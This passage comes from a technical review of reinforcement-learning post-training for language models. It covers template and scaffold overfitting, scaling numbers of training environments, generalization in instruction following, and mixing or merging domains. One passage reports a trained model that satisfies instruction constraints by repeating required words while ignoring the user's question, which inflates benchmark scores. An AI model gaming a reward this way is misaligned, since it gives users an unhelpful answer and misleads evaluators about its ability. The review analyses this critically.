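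$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}G_k=G_{\text{shared}}+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\xi_k.$$

A run with one template follows $G_{\text{shared}}+\xi_1$ at every step and keeps reinforcing the habits in $\xi_1$. If the template-specific parts are similar in size and point in unrelated directions, averaging over $K$ templates shrinks them by a factor of $\sqrt K$. About 28% of their typical size would remain with 13 templates, and about 17% with 35.

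However, habits that suit every template don't cancel. The grader checks only boxed answers, so boxing is reinforced under every template even though it isn't a mathematical skill. The evidence for the argument is also indirect, consisting of accuracy and entropy curves that are smoother with varied templates.

The table shows the best average accuracy on five maths benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | DAPO | PrAg-PO |
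|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.1% | 42.6% | 44.1% | 45.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 48.9% | 52.8% | 54.4% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 25.2% | 48.7% | 53.9% | 56.2% |

DAPO is the fairer baseline. Lu and colleagues' version of it leaves out dynamic sampling but, like PrAg-PO, uses DAPO's clipping rule and no KL penalty, so the two methods differ mainly in the templates and their format rewards. PrAg-PO's 1.1-point lead over DAPO on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B comes almost entirely from one benchmark. Its 3.8-point lead on the distilled DeepSeek model is more convincing because it did better on all five benchmarks.

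All of these scores come from the checkpoint that did best on the same benchmarks. This favours PrAg-PO, whose runs stayed stable for longer, giving it more good checkpoints to choose from. The reported variation comes from running one trained model five times, so it doesn't measure how much results would differ between training runs. The largest model has only 1.7 billion parameters, so the gains may not hold for larger ones.

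PrAg-PO's clearest benefit was stability. The baselines collapsed after roughly 400 to 1,500 steps, while PrAg-PO kept improving for more than 2,000, although it can still collapse eventually. Repeated problems probably did not cause the early collapse, because at 128 problems per step the baselines had used each one only about 6 to 23 times, and Tan and colleagues found no harm from up to 25 uses. A much stronger KL penalty also delayed the collapse, but accuracy stayed well below PrAg-PO's.

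Without the format rewards, the model ignored most of the instructions, wrote its solutions in free form and collapsed at around 1,500 steps. When the reward depends only on the final answer, a policy that ignores the template scores as well as one that follows it, just as a model trained on fixed Sokoban commands did not need to read them. Training on varied templates therefore also requires a reward for following the template.

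Adding more kinds of template didn't always help. The distilled DeepSeek model's responses already often expressed self-doubt, and templates with instructions to check its work slightly lowered its accuracy, so Lu and colleagues removed those templates.

The main tests used each model's default template, so training on varied templates improved results even in the usual format, whereas Aissi and colleagues' models lost some peak performance. The single-template runs in the text games did not collapse, which may be why varying the templates helped less there.

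### Reworded questions about images

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, measured template overfitting in larger models that answer questions about images. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B on exam, medical and legal questions. They compared GRPO with one template, GRPO with five, and their own method, PIRL, which uses the same five templates and adds a new reward and a consistency penalty.

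They then tested each model in the standard template and in one drawn from a set of up to 15 that kept the task's meaning. The table gives the unweighted average over their seven benchmarks, first for the standard template and then for the changed ones.

| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% → 49.9% | 55.4% → 55.8% |
| GRPO, one template | 52.2% → 49.2% | 57.5% → 56.3% |
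| GRPO, five templates | 51.5% → 50.4% | 57.0% → 56.1% |
| PIRL | 52.8% → 52.7% | 58.4% → 57.8% |

The older model gained 2.3 points in the standard template after single-template GRPO, but lost the entire gain when the wording changed. The drop was largest on questions about pathology images, from 48.1% to 41.4%. The newer model kept part of its gain. Training with five templates reduced the drop for both models, and much more for the older one.

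Tang and colleagues explain the problem with a version of the tie that Barzdukas and colleagues described. A policy that always answers in the training format can earn as much reward in training as one that answers in whatever format the prompt requests. If 20% of users' prompts request a format that training left out, and an answer in the wrong format earns 0 instead of 1, the first policy scores 0.2 lower on average than the second, a difference that would not have appeared in the training reward.

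The usual reward worsens the problem because a correct answer in the wrong format gets zero, the same as a wrong answer. PIRL gives 1 for a correct answer in the requested format, 0 for a wrong answer in that format and −1 if the grader can't find an answer. It also searches for small changes to the instruction's numerical representation that lower the reward, and penalizes the model for responding differently when those changes are made.

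It is unclear how much these additions matter. On the exam questions, the older model lost 2.3 points under changed templates after ordinary GRPO. It lost nothing after training with five templates and the new reward, and gained 0.6 points with full PIRL. Tang and colleagues treat differences of up to 1.5 points as inconclusive, so they don't claim that the search for harmful changes is necessary. Training with five templates alone led to a loss of only about 0.6 points, so it is a sensible first step.

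Training on varied templates helped less when the test changed more than the template. When a second test mutated the inputs, the older model's accuracy on radiology questions fell by 12.1 points if it had been trained with single-template GRPO, 9.1 if trained with five templates and 7.3 if trained with PIRL. The untrained model's accuracy rose by 1.4 points. On one maths benchmark, every version, including the untrained one, lost about 47 to 49 points because the test turned multiple-choice questions into open ones. This changed the task, so the result provides little evidence about template overfitting.

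### Agents tied to one tool interface

An agent's prompt also includes the names and descriptions of its tools and the format for calling them. A program called a scaffold supplies this information, carries out the model's tool calls and returns the results. Developers often train a coding agent in one scaffold, and users then run it in another.

In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) tested four fine-tuned coding models, and the models they were fine-tuned from, in four scaffolds. The table gives the percentage of 500 real software issues that each model resolved.

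| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (starting model) | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| SERA | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-30B (starting model) | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

SWE-Lego did so badly in OpenCode because the scaffold couldn't parse the format of its tool calls. Nex-N1 was trained on trajectories in several formats but still lost about half its score in OpenCode and an even larger share in mini-swe-agent.

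Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes the gap, because the starting models' scores vary by fewer points. The evidence is weaker if each drop is measured as a percentage of the model's score. Qwen3-32B, a starting model, lost 72% of its score between OpenHands and mini-swe-agent, more than any of the three models fine-tuned from it. The fine-tuned models also beat their starting models in 15 of 16 comparisons, so most of the skill carried over at least partly. Some of the OpenHands scores come from the models' developers and may not be fully comparable with the rest.

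*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) gives stronger evidence that agents can depend on the interface they were trained with. It renamed the command "go to" in a household game to "navigate to". Agents fine-tuned on recorded trajectories kept writing "go to", even after repeated messages that the action was invalid. Agents without this fine-tuning almost never made this mistake.

Those agents had learned by imitation, but reinforcement learning can have the same effect. In *One Task, Many Interfaces*, Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) used GRPO to train models with 3 and 4 billion parameters on 3,920 examples of tool use. Changing the interface without changing the task reduced accuracy by nearly 25%. During training, a model can pick the right tool just by recognizing its name or its position in the list.

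Training on many interfaces removes some of these shortcuts, but Tajdini and colleagues point out that the model can still fit every training variant and fail on a new kind of change. They replaced tool names with neutral labels such as "function_01" and showed each example in two versions, the second of which relabelled and reordered the tools and added a worse copy of each, such as a slower or outdated one. They then penalized the model for choosing differently between equivalent tools. This recovered 10.5% of accuracy under unfamiliar changes without lowering it on the original interface, and it did better than varied interfaces alone. The penalty resembles Aissi and colleagues' contrastive loss but compares action choices instead of internal representations.

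*Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) also suggests that models overfit to the templates they are trained in. The study used reinforcement learning on a mixture of seven variants of the tool descriptions. Performance rose by 3.0 points on those variants but by only 0.3 points on others.

Developers of larger models report better results from varied tools and templates. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) found that performance on the same software benchmark rose with the number of tool-call templates in training, even when the amount of data was fixed. The finished 80-billion-parameter model resolved 70.6% to 71.3% of issues in three scaffolds, but its training data included trajectories from all three, so this result only covers familiar scaffolds. Earlier in the model's development, training in one scaffold had transferred only weakly to others. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026)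 reports robust performance in eight configurations from six scaffold families and links it to the varied tools and formats in the training data, but a comparison between finished configurations can't isolate that cause.

Some developers prefer to standardize. *ACLArena* (2026) converts all its tool calls to one template, arguing that several formats for the same operation fragment the training signal and make skills harder to transfer between tasks. This is reasonable for a developer who also controls the scaffold, or who can put a translator between the model and other people's tools. Tajdini and colleagues use such a translator to turn real tool names into neutral labels and back. A model that has to work directly in scaffolds its developer has never seen needs to be trained on varied interfaces and tested on ones left out of training.

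## Does training on more kinds of task help on unseen ones?

Researchers studied this question in game-playing agents before they studied it in language models. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game where a character must reach a coin at the far end of each level without hitting an obstacle. A program generates each level from a number, so researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others. Agents trained on few levels failed on new ones, but the gap between performance on training levels and new levels closed as researchers added more training levels. With enough levels and training time, agents played nearly perfectly on all levels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extended the approach to 16 games, known as Procgen.

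Users bring language models kinds of problem that were never in the training set, whereas a new CoinRun level is still the same game. Researchers usually add a new kind of problem as an environment, but they disagree about what counts as one. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word for a change in the rules of interaction, such as the available actions or the feedback, and classes new goals under the same rules as new tasks. Most of the experiments below follow a looser definition, under which sorting a list and solving a Sudoku are two environments, even though the model answers both in a single message.

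### From one environment to 256

For *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) built 400 environments by hand. Each consists of a prompt template, a program that generates problems at a chosen level of difficulty, and a program that checks the answer. In the sorting environment, the template contains an instruction to sort a list in ascending order, the generator makes longer lists at higher levels, and the checker compares the response with the output of an ordinary sorting program. In some environments, checking is much easier than solving. For integration problems, for example, the generator creates a function and gives the model its derivative to integrate. The checker only has to differentiate the model's answer and compare the result with that derivative.

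The researchers randomly set aside 50 environments and generated 50 problems from each, making a test of 2,500 problems. They formed four training collections from the remaining environments, each containing all the smaller ones. The smallest had only multiplication, the second added division, sorting and a number game, the third had 16 environments, and the largest had 256. They trained four models on each collection, using the same setup. One was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model, and the others were 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models, two of which had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning. For all four models, accuracy on the held-out environments rose with each larger collection.

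The multiplication environment can generate as many different problems as the trainer wants, so a shortage of unique prompts can't explain why it did worst. More multiplication problems would not break the kind of tie that Barzdukas and colleagues described, in which a policy that can only multiply earns the same reward as one that can also plan a route. Adding a route-finding environment would break it, because only the second policy could do well there.

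### Keeping each environment at the right difficulty

Zeng and colleagues also raise the difficulty of each environment as the model improves. Training starts at level 0, and the trainer adds the next level once the model gets at least 90% of its attempts right at the current top level. The trainer samples problems only from the four highest levels added so far.

They compared adaptive difficulty with fixed ranges of difficulty by training the Qwen model on sorting alone and on multiplication alone. With only levels 0 and 1, the model eventually mastered everything and stopped learning, because every prompt had become zero-variance. With levels up to 20 or 100, some prompts always remained useful, but far fewer than with adaptive difficulty. Adaptive training matched or beat training on levels 0 to 20, even on a test drawn from those levels, and it did better on the held-out environments.

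A developer could perhaps find a good fixed range for one environment, but could hardly do so for hundreds. After 400 steps, the highest level the models had reached ranged from 0 to 12 across the 256 environments. A fixed range of 0 to 20 covers all these levels, yet it gave worse results for all four models. In an environment where the model had got no further than level 2, about six in seven problems from that range would have been above its level.

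The study's best-known result comes from training on all 400 environments. The training started from ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model that had already trained for over 20,000 GPU hours on about 136,000 problems, until it stopped improving. A further 1,100 GPU hours on the new environments raised its average on six benchmarks of maths, coding and logic by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the original training for 3,600 GPU hours raised the average by only 0.49 points.

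The environments in this comparison were new to the model, numerous and adaptive in difficulty, so the 3.37 points reflect the combined effect of all three. A saturated model might improve on any fresh data. A second experiment partly addresses this by comparing two datasets that were both new to the model. Both runs started from OpenThinker3-1.5B, which had not had reinforcement learning for reasoning. After the same number of steps, the model trained on the 400 environments averaged about two points higher than the one trained on 103,000 hard maths problems. It did better on coding and logic and about as well on AIME. However, the maths problems differed from the environments in two ways, because they covered only one subject and their difficulty was fixed.

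### Spreading the same number of problems over more tasks

A stricter way to separate variety from volume is to fix the total number of problems, as *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) did with environments written by a language model. The model started from about 100 keywords, such as "graph coloring", and wrote problem generators and checkers in Python, of which 418 passed the quality filters. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three sets of about 16,000 problems each and tested it on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), the difficult reasoning tasks that Longpre and colleagues also used.

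| Environments | Problems in each | BBH accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 65.9% |
| 25 | 640 | 71.2% |
| 100 | 160 | 69.9% |
| 400 | 40 | 75.2% |

The largest number of environments clearly gave the best result, but 100 did slightly worse than 25. Each set was drawn at random only once, so the particular environments in it may have mattered as much as their number. Training on 25 environments produced more than half of the full gain.

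The gain also depends on whether the prompt includes worked examples. These scores come from prompts without any, where the model trained on the full dataset beat the untrained model by 9.3 points. With three worked examples in the prompt, the trained model reached 73.2% and the untrained model 70.4%, a difference of 2.8 points. Part of what the model learned from the 400 environments was apparently how to approach such questions, which it can also learn from a few examples.

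Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, made a similar comparison with four coding environments:

- Induction: write a program that turns given inputs into given outputs.
- Deduction: work out what a given program will output.
- Abduction: find an input that makes a given program produce a given output.
- Fuzzing: find an input that makes a program fail a test.

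One study trained Qwen3-8B Base either on 20,000 induction problems or on 5,000 problems of each of four kinds. The model trained on all four kinds did better on two maths benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, it solved slightly fewer problems on the first try but more within ten tries. The induction-only model got better at easy programming problems but worse at medium ones, a trade-off that the model trained on four kinds did not show.

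The same pattern appeared when the researchers compared the 20,000 mixed synthetic problems with 25,000 real problems from programming contests. Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, too, did better on maths and on LiveCodeBench with ten tries per problem after training on the synthetic mixture, even though that set was smaller. Training Qwen on 81,000 contest problems instead of 25,000 hardly improved its results. With the same amount of training, adding 20,000 synthetic induction problems to the 25,000 contest problems gave better results than the set of 81,000 on most coding measures.

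The slight loss on the first try matters to a developer who only wants a good programming model. The model had to write a program in a quarter of the mixed problems, and the rest trained related skills. Whether the mix is worth that loss depends on how often users will ask for something other than programs.

### Returns from more tool environments

For agents that use tools, an environment includes a database and a set of functions that read or change it, which comes closer to the stricter definition. *Agent-World* (2026) trained on 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978 such environments. The average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with all of them. The increases were large up to 500 environments and smaller after that. About half of the total gain came from a web-search test, where the score rose from 7.0% to 47.0%, so the benefit was less even across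 tests than the average suggests.

In *EnvFactory*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also report diminishing returns, on a much smaller scale. They built 85 environments with 842 tools, for areas such as travel and finance, and trained three Qwen3 models on 50, 75 or all 85 of them, using instruction tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Every model's score on a test of multi-turn tool use rose at each step. The step from 50 to 75 helped more than the step from 75 to 85, but it also added 25 environments rather than 10, so a larger gain would be expected even if every environment were equally useful. *Agent-World* is better evidence that returns diminish because it covers a far wider range.

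When datasets come from different developers, the one with more environments doesn't always produce a better model. On the same test, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 48.5% after training on Xu and colleagues' 85 environments, 45.0% with a rival set of 191, and 40.8% with one of 526. These datasets also differ in how realistic the requests are and in how their developers trained the models, so the comparison doesn't show that fewer environments are better.

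Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, found that adding training environments sometimes raised performance and sometimes lowered it. They collected 200 environments in which the model sees images, such as a picture of a game board, and increased the number used in training while keeping the total computation fixed. They then looked for a smaller set that would work better.

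They recorded 40 attempts at each environment and had GPT-5 break them down into abilities, such as identifying a target's position. This produced 72 core abilities. A selection program then added environments one at a time, favouring those that required abilities not yet covered. It penalized environments that resembled the ones already chosen or whose gradients opposed theirs, a sign that training on one would undo progress on the other. The program needed 30 environments to cover all 72 abilities. The table shows results on held-out environments, first the success rate on single-turn tasks and then a normalized score on multi-turn tasks.

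| Training environments | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 / 9.5 | 16.3 / 11.2 |
| All 200 | 17.6 / 8.3 | 19.6 / 12.5 |
| 30 at random | 17.9 / 7.1 | 20.8 / 9.5 |
| 30 selected | 21.0 / 12.2 | 23.2 / 17.0 |

With the same total computation, a model trained on all 200 environments gets only 15% as much practice in each as one trained on 30. That could explain why the full set did badly, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not have been fully trained on some environments. But a model trained on 30 random environments got as much practice in each as one trained on the selected 30, and it did no better overall than the model trained on the full set. The choice of environments therefore mattered more than their number. Removing the penalty for opposing gradients lowered the smaller model's multi-turn score from 12.2 to 6.8, while removing the penalty for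 similarity lowered it only to 11.0.

This is consistent with *RLVE*, where all the environments were text. Zhu and colleagues converted one set of their environments to text and compared one model trained on all of them with separate models trained on one environment each. Mixing lowered the average score by 1.3% with text and by 10.7% with images. The tasks had the same rules in both versions, so the extra interference came from having to read the game state from an image.

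### Following new kinds of instruction

An instruction to a chatbot can contain several small tasks, or constraints, such as keeping to three sentences or mentioning a certain word twice. IFEval, a widely used benchmark, tests 25 types of constraint that a short program can check. Developers often build training data from the same 25 types, and by 2025 even models with 2 billion parameters scored above 80%. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced IFBench, a benchmark with 58 other types. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on it.

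The researchers conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval's constraints. The difference between the two scores is weak evidence for this, because they made the new constraints hard on purpose. One requires two statements for every question throughout the response, which is difficult even for a model that has never trained on IFEval's constraint types.

"Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following" reports RLVR experiments that combined IFEval's 25 types of constraint with 29 new ones, none of which appear in IFBench. An 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model's score rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, so training on some types of constraint evidently helps with others.

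It is less clear that more types help more. In a further experiment, the researchers trained on their own 29 types plus between 5 and 25 of IFEval's. Adding more of IFEval's types raised the IFEval score but had little effect on IFBench. *VerIF* (2025) used only five broad types in training (length, keywords, format, content and style) and still improved performance on most of IFEval's types, including some it had not trained on, though the improvement was larger for those it had. A moderate number of types may therefore be enough to teach a model to attend to constraints, while particular skills, such as counting words, need separate practice.

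Varying the number of constraints per prompt and the numbers inside those constraints also helped. Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints gave better results than training on up to three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts at most two. A model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than one trained on the tested range. Training on a wider range that included the tested one worked as well as training on the tested range alone, and often better.

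The gains partly reflect the model putting the constraints ahead of answering the question, which the reward did not check. When one prompt asked how a flower shop could maximize its profit and required certain words, the trained model repeated those words over and over. This response would pass IFBench, so IFBench scores overstate how much more useful the model had become. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

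### Variety, difficulty or closeness to the test

A larger collection of tasks could improve results for reasons other than variety. It may contain more problems in total, harder problems, or problems that happen to resemble the test. The main comparisons differ in how well they rule out these explanations.

| Comparison | More problems | Harder problems | Closer to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, 1 to 256 environments | Ruled out | Largely ruled out | Possible |
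| He and colleagues, 25 to 400 environments | Ruled out | Unlikely | Possible |
| Sancaktar and colleagues, one or four environments | Ruled out | Possible | Possible |
| Xu and colleagues, 50 to 85 environments | Possible | Possible | Possible |

Difficulty is least likely to explain the results of *RLVE*, because every environment got harder as the model improved. The model trained only on multiplication kept getting problems near the limit of its ability and still did worst on the test. He et al. spread the problems in each set evenly over five difficulty levels, which is a weaker control because a given level isn't equally hard in every environment.

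Difficulty is a serious alternative explanation for the coding environments, since Sancaktar and colleagues found that it can change the results on its own. Training on about 3,000 problems of medium difficulty worked better overall than training on the same number of easy or hard ones. In another experiment, they compared two sets of synthetic problems matched for difficulty, one inspired by solutions to contest problems and the other by random pieces of open-source code. When they added each set to the 25,000 contest problems, the more varied set, based on random code, gave better results on LiveCodeBench. The two sets did about equally well without the contest problems, so the benefit of this variety was small.

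The hardest explanation to exclude is that some training environments closely resemble the test ones. Zeng and colleagues divided their environments at random, which left similar environments on both sides. For example, the test includes finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, and the training collection of 256 includes counting such trees and finding them in networks with one-way links. A larger collection is more likely to contain a close match for any given test environment, so accuracy would rise with collection size even if models learned only from close matches. The gains on the six outside benchmarks are harder to explain this way, but the researchers didn't compare collections of different sizes on those benchmarks.

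The problem is more direct in *RESYN*, where He and colleagues got keywords by showing a language model one problem from each BBH task and one from each task in another benchmark. They then added topics of their own. The keywords include date calculation and matching parentheses, both of which BBH tests. A set of 25 environments can cover at most about a quarter of the keywords, while a set of 400 covers nearly all. The researchers say that keywords of one or two words are unlikely to leak test questions, but they do steer the environments towards the test's subjects. The full dataset also raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 82.3% to 91.4%. This is better evidence of broad transfer, though it doesn't show that the number of environments caused the gain.

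In the coding study, the similarity between one kind of training problem and maths could explain the better maths results. Deduction problems, which involve working out a program's output by hand, require careful step-by-step calculation and are arguably more like maths problems than writing a program is. Training on 20,000 deduction problems alone would show whether the model needed all four kinds or just that one.

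The remedy is to leave whole families of related tasks out of training, as Wei and colleagues did for FLAN. Their results are still some of the clearest evidence that variety itself helps, but they come from instruction tuning. Pyatkin and colleagues tried something similar with reinforcement learning, removing one category of IFEval's constraints at a time. Removing the constraints on upper and lower case, or those on format, barely affected the IFEval score. Removing those on length or keywords lowered it more, which suggests that the model had not learned to count words or sentences from the other constraints.

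## Do subject areas help or hurt each other when mixed?

A developer with several kinds of training prompt also has to decide how much of each to use. Code prompts might improve a model's maths, or they might take training time away from maths prompts that would improve it more. Researchers study this with data-mixing ablations, in which they train copies of one model on different combinations of subject areas, or domains, and test every copy on every domain.

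### What has to stay fixed

Adding a domain usually also increases the total amount of training. Suppose a run makes ten passes over 10,000 maths prompts, and the developer wants to know how adding code prompts would affect the maths score. The developer can set up the comparison in two ways.

| Run | Maths prompts | Code prompts | Uses of maths prompts | Uses of all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
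| Maths alone | 10,000 | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Mixed, same total | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Mixed, same maths | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |

If the maths score falls in the run with the same total, where code prompts replace some maths prompts, the model may just have had too little maths practice. If it rises, the code prompts helped maths more than the prompts they replaced. If the score falls in the run that adds code and keeps the same amount of maths, that suggests the code interfered. A rise in that run could come from the extra updates alone.

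The number of rollouts per prompt, the limit on response length and the rule for choosing a checkpoint also have to match. *FEAST* (2026) notes that when the budget for generating responses is fixed, adding prompts from one domain leaves room for fewer from the others, so a domain can do worse even if no update harms it.

Tasks with equal numbers of prompts can still have unequal influence on training. *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (Wu, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) found that some tasks produce much larger gradients than others and so dominate the joint update. The model did not learn more on the tasks with larger gradients, and on some of them it learned much less.

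### Maths, code and puzzles in every combination

In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths, programming and logic puzzles separately, in pairs and all together. They used 20,000 maths prompts (half from the Countdown number game), 12,000 programming problems and 7,800 puzzles. The puzzles were logic grids and "knights and knaves" problems, where the model works out which characters always lie. The last column of the table averages seven benchmarks, three in maths and two in each of the other domains.

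| Training prompts | Maths | Code | Puzzles | Seven-benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 22.48 | 67.46 | 9.07 | 31.50 |
| Maths | 47.48 | 64.23 | 22.42 | 45.11 |
| Code | 19.17 | 73.95 | 22.55 | 35.78 |
| Puzzles | 29.47 | 71.35 | 61.98 | 50.72 |
| Maths and puzzles | 49.72 | 44.90 | 49.78 | 48.36 |
| Puzzles and code | 32.06 | 74.88 | 55.15 | 50.89 |
| Maths and code | 47.22 | 75.06 | 25.34 | 48.92 |
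| All three | 49.75 | 73.63 | 49.73 | 56.57 |

The three-way mix had the best average by 5.7 points, but some individual scores fell. Puzzle accuracy was 12 points lower than after training on puzzles alone, mostly because accuracy on knights and knaves dropped from 89.29% to 68.14%. The code score was slightly lower than after training on code alone. On Countdown, the three-way model scored 52.33%, compared with 66.35% for the model trained on maths and puzzles.

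The size of the overall lead is uncertain. One of the maths benchmarks has only 30 problems, of which the three-way model solved seven and the models trained on pairs solved three or four. This difference accounts for 1.4 to 1.9 points of the lead.

The controls are also weak. The three-way mix had about five times as many prompts as the puzzle set. Li and colleagues trained on puzzles alone for 25 passes with five rollouts per prompt, but used 12 passes with eight rollouts for any mixture that included maths. The three-way model therefore practised each puzzle about half as often, which could explain part of its lower puzzle score. The researchers attribute the lower score to puzzles needing a high degree of specialization.

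Some of the apparent transfer between domains probably comes from better answer formatting. Training a base model on code alone raised its accuracy on one set of logic puzzles from 0.27% to 31.24%, but the instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 31.50% before any reinforcement learning. The base model could evidently solve many of these puzzles but rarely gave its answers in a format the grader could parse.

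Formatting may also explain the worst result in the table, the code score of 44.90 after training on maths and puzzles. The entire drop came from one benchmark, which has no worked examples in its prompts and fell from 70.12% to 25.00%. The other benchmark, which has three worked examples in each prompt, stayed at 64.80%. If the model had lost its ability to program, both scores should have fallen.

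The effect of code training also depended on the starting model. It lowered the base model's accuracy on MATH500 from 56.4% to 50.8%, but raised the instruction-tuned model's from 69.0% to 72.0%. Li and colleagues found that the base model's outputs had inconsistent formats, which kept the grader from extracting answers outside code.

### Choosing by the average or by the weakest domain

The best mixture depends on how the developer combines the scores. Suppose a developer can train on only two domains and is choosing between two of the pairs above.

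| Measure | Puzzles and code | Maths and puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-benchmark average | 50.89 | 48.36 |
| Score in the weakest domain | 32.06 (maths) | 44.90 (code) |
| Smallest change from the untrained model | +7.42 (code) | −22.56 (code) |

The puzzles and code pair has the higher overall average, but maths and puzzles is better by almost 13 points when each pair is judged by its weakest domain. Raw scores from different domains are hard to compare, though, because 45% on fairly easy programming tests can be a worse result than 32% on a set that includes competition maths. Puzzles and code is also better when measured by change from the untrained model, since it improved scores in every domain while maths and puzzles greatly lowered the code score.

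Developers can also weight the domains by how often users will need them. The maths and puzzles mix leads by 17.66 points in maths, while the puzzles and code mix leads by 29.98 in code and 5.37 in puzzles. If the remaining requests are split equally between code and puzzles, the maths and puzzles mix is better only when more than half of all requests are maths. The three-way mix beats both pairs on the first two measures and comes close to the better pair on the third (+6.17), so a developer who can train on all three domains mostly avoids having to choose between the pairs.

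### The order of the domains

Developers often add domains one after another, so their order may matter. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts from each of four domains: maths, science, knights-and-knaves logic and other puzzles. They first trained on one domain at a time, then on every ordered pair.

The largest effect was between science and maths. A model trained only on science scored 38.3% on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. When maths training followed, the score fell by 12.9 points to 25.4%, about what guessing would achieve. When maths came first, the model scored 40.8%, 2.5 points higher than with science alone. The final maths score was also higher when maths came first, at 83.3% compared with 77.8%.

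Both orders use the same prompts, so the amount of data can't explain the difference. The effect recurred when Yang and colleagues added a third domain. They tried all six orders of maths, science and puzzles, and all six of maths, science and logic. Final science scores were between 35.9% and 39.4% whenever maths came before science, and between 26.3% and 32.4% whenever maths came after.

They offer no tested explanation. The later maths training may have changed how the model answers. The science prompts were all multiple-choice, and the model scored only about 10% on GPQA at the start of training, well below chance. Science training must have taught it to pick an option, and maths training may have undone some of that.

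Mixing the domains avoided the worst outcomes. The table shows average accuracy across the three domains in each set.

| Training | Maths, science, puzzles | Maths, science, logic |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each domain | 47.06 | 69.73 |
| Worst order | 41.38 | 56.34 |
| Best order | 47.03 | 69.99 |
| All three mixed | 47.65 | 71.94 |

The mixed models were best on average, but scored about two to three points lower in maths than a model trained on maths alone. Most of their advantage in the second column comes from logic, where the mixed model scored 95.4% and the logic-only model 88.1%. But the logic-only model reached 97.7% accuracy in the researchers' training logs. The benefit of mixing for logic may therefore depend on how the researchers ran the test, which makes the mixed models' average lead less certain.

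### One joint run or several merged experts

Another option is to train a separate expert for each domain and then merge the experts. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared this with joint training on maths, coding, science, instruction following and tool use. The researchers instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 14 million examples. They then trained five experts for 400 steps each and one joint model for 1,000 steps on all five prompt sets, which total about 88,000 prompts.

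They merged the experts in several ways. One method, TIES-merging, takes each expert's weight changes from the shared starting model, discards the small ones, and combines only those that move a weight in the same direction. Another is distillation, where a student model writes its own responses and training moves its next-token probabilities towards those of the expert for the prompt's domain.

| Method | Steps of reinforcement learning | GPU hours | Average on nine benchmarks |
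|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 1,000 | 10,051 | 61.18 |
| Five experts, TIES-merging | 5 × 400 | 15,779 | 61.00 |
| Five experts, distillation | 5 × 400 | 17,230 | 61.57 |
| Five experts, shorter training, merged | 5 × 200 | – | 57.03 |

Joint training did about as well as distillation while using 58.3% as many GPU hours. With the same number of steps, it scored 4.15 points higher than merging.

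Training on other domains seems to have helped with maths and tool use. Maths prompts made up a quarter of the joint set, so the joint model trained on about 32,000 of them, compared with 51,200 for the maths expert. The joint model still scored higher on AIME 2025 (73.39% against 70.42%). It used less than a third as many tool-use prompts as the tool-use expert but scored slightly higher on tool use (60.74% against 59.14%). In coding, it did slightly worse than the coding expert (63.21% against 65.00%). The joint run was longer overall, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training.

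The researchers also compared the joint model with the maths expert on each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, using 64 attempts per problem. They count 16 problems where the joint model did better, 11 where it did worse and 3 ties, but their results table shows 12 better, 9 worse and 9 tied. By either count, the small average gain combines larger gains and losses on individual problems. Accuracy rose from 5% to 55% on one problem and fell from 81% to 58% on another. Without the three largest gains, the joint model would have scored below the maths expert.

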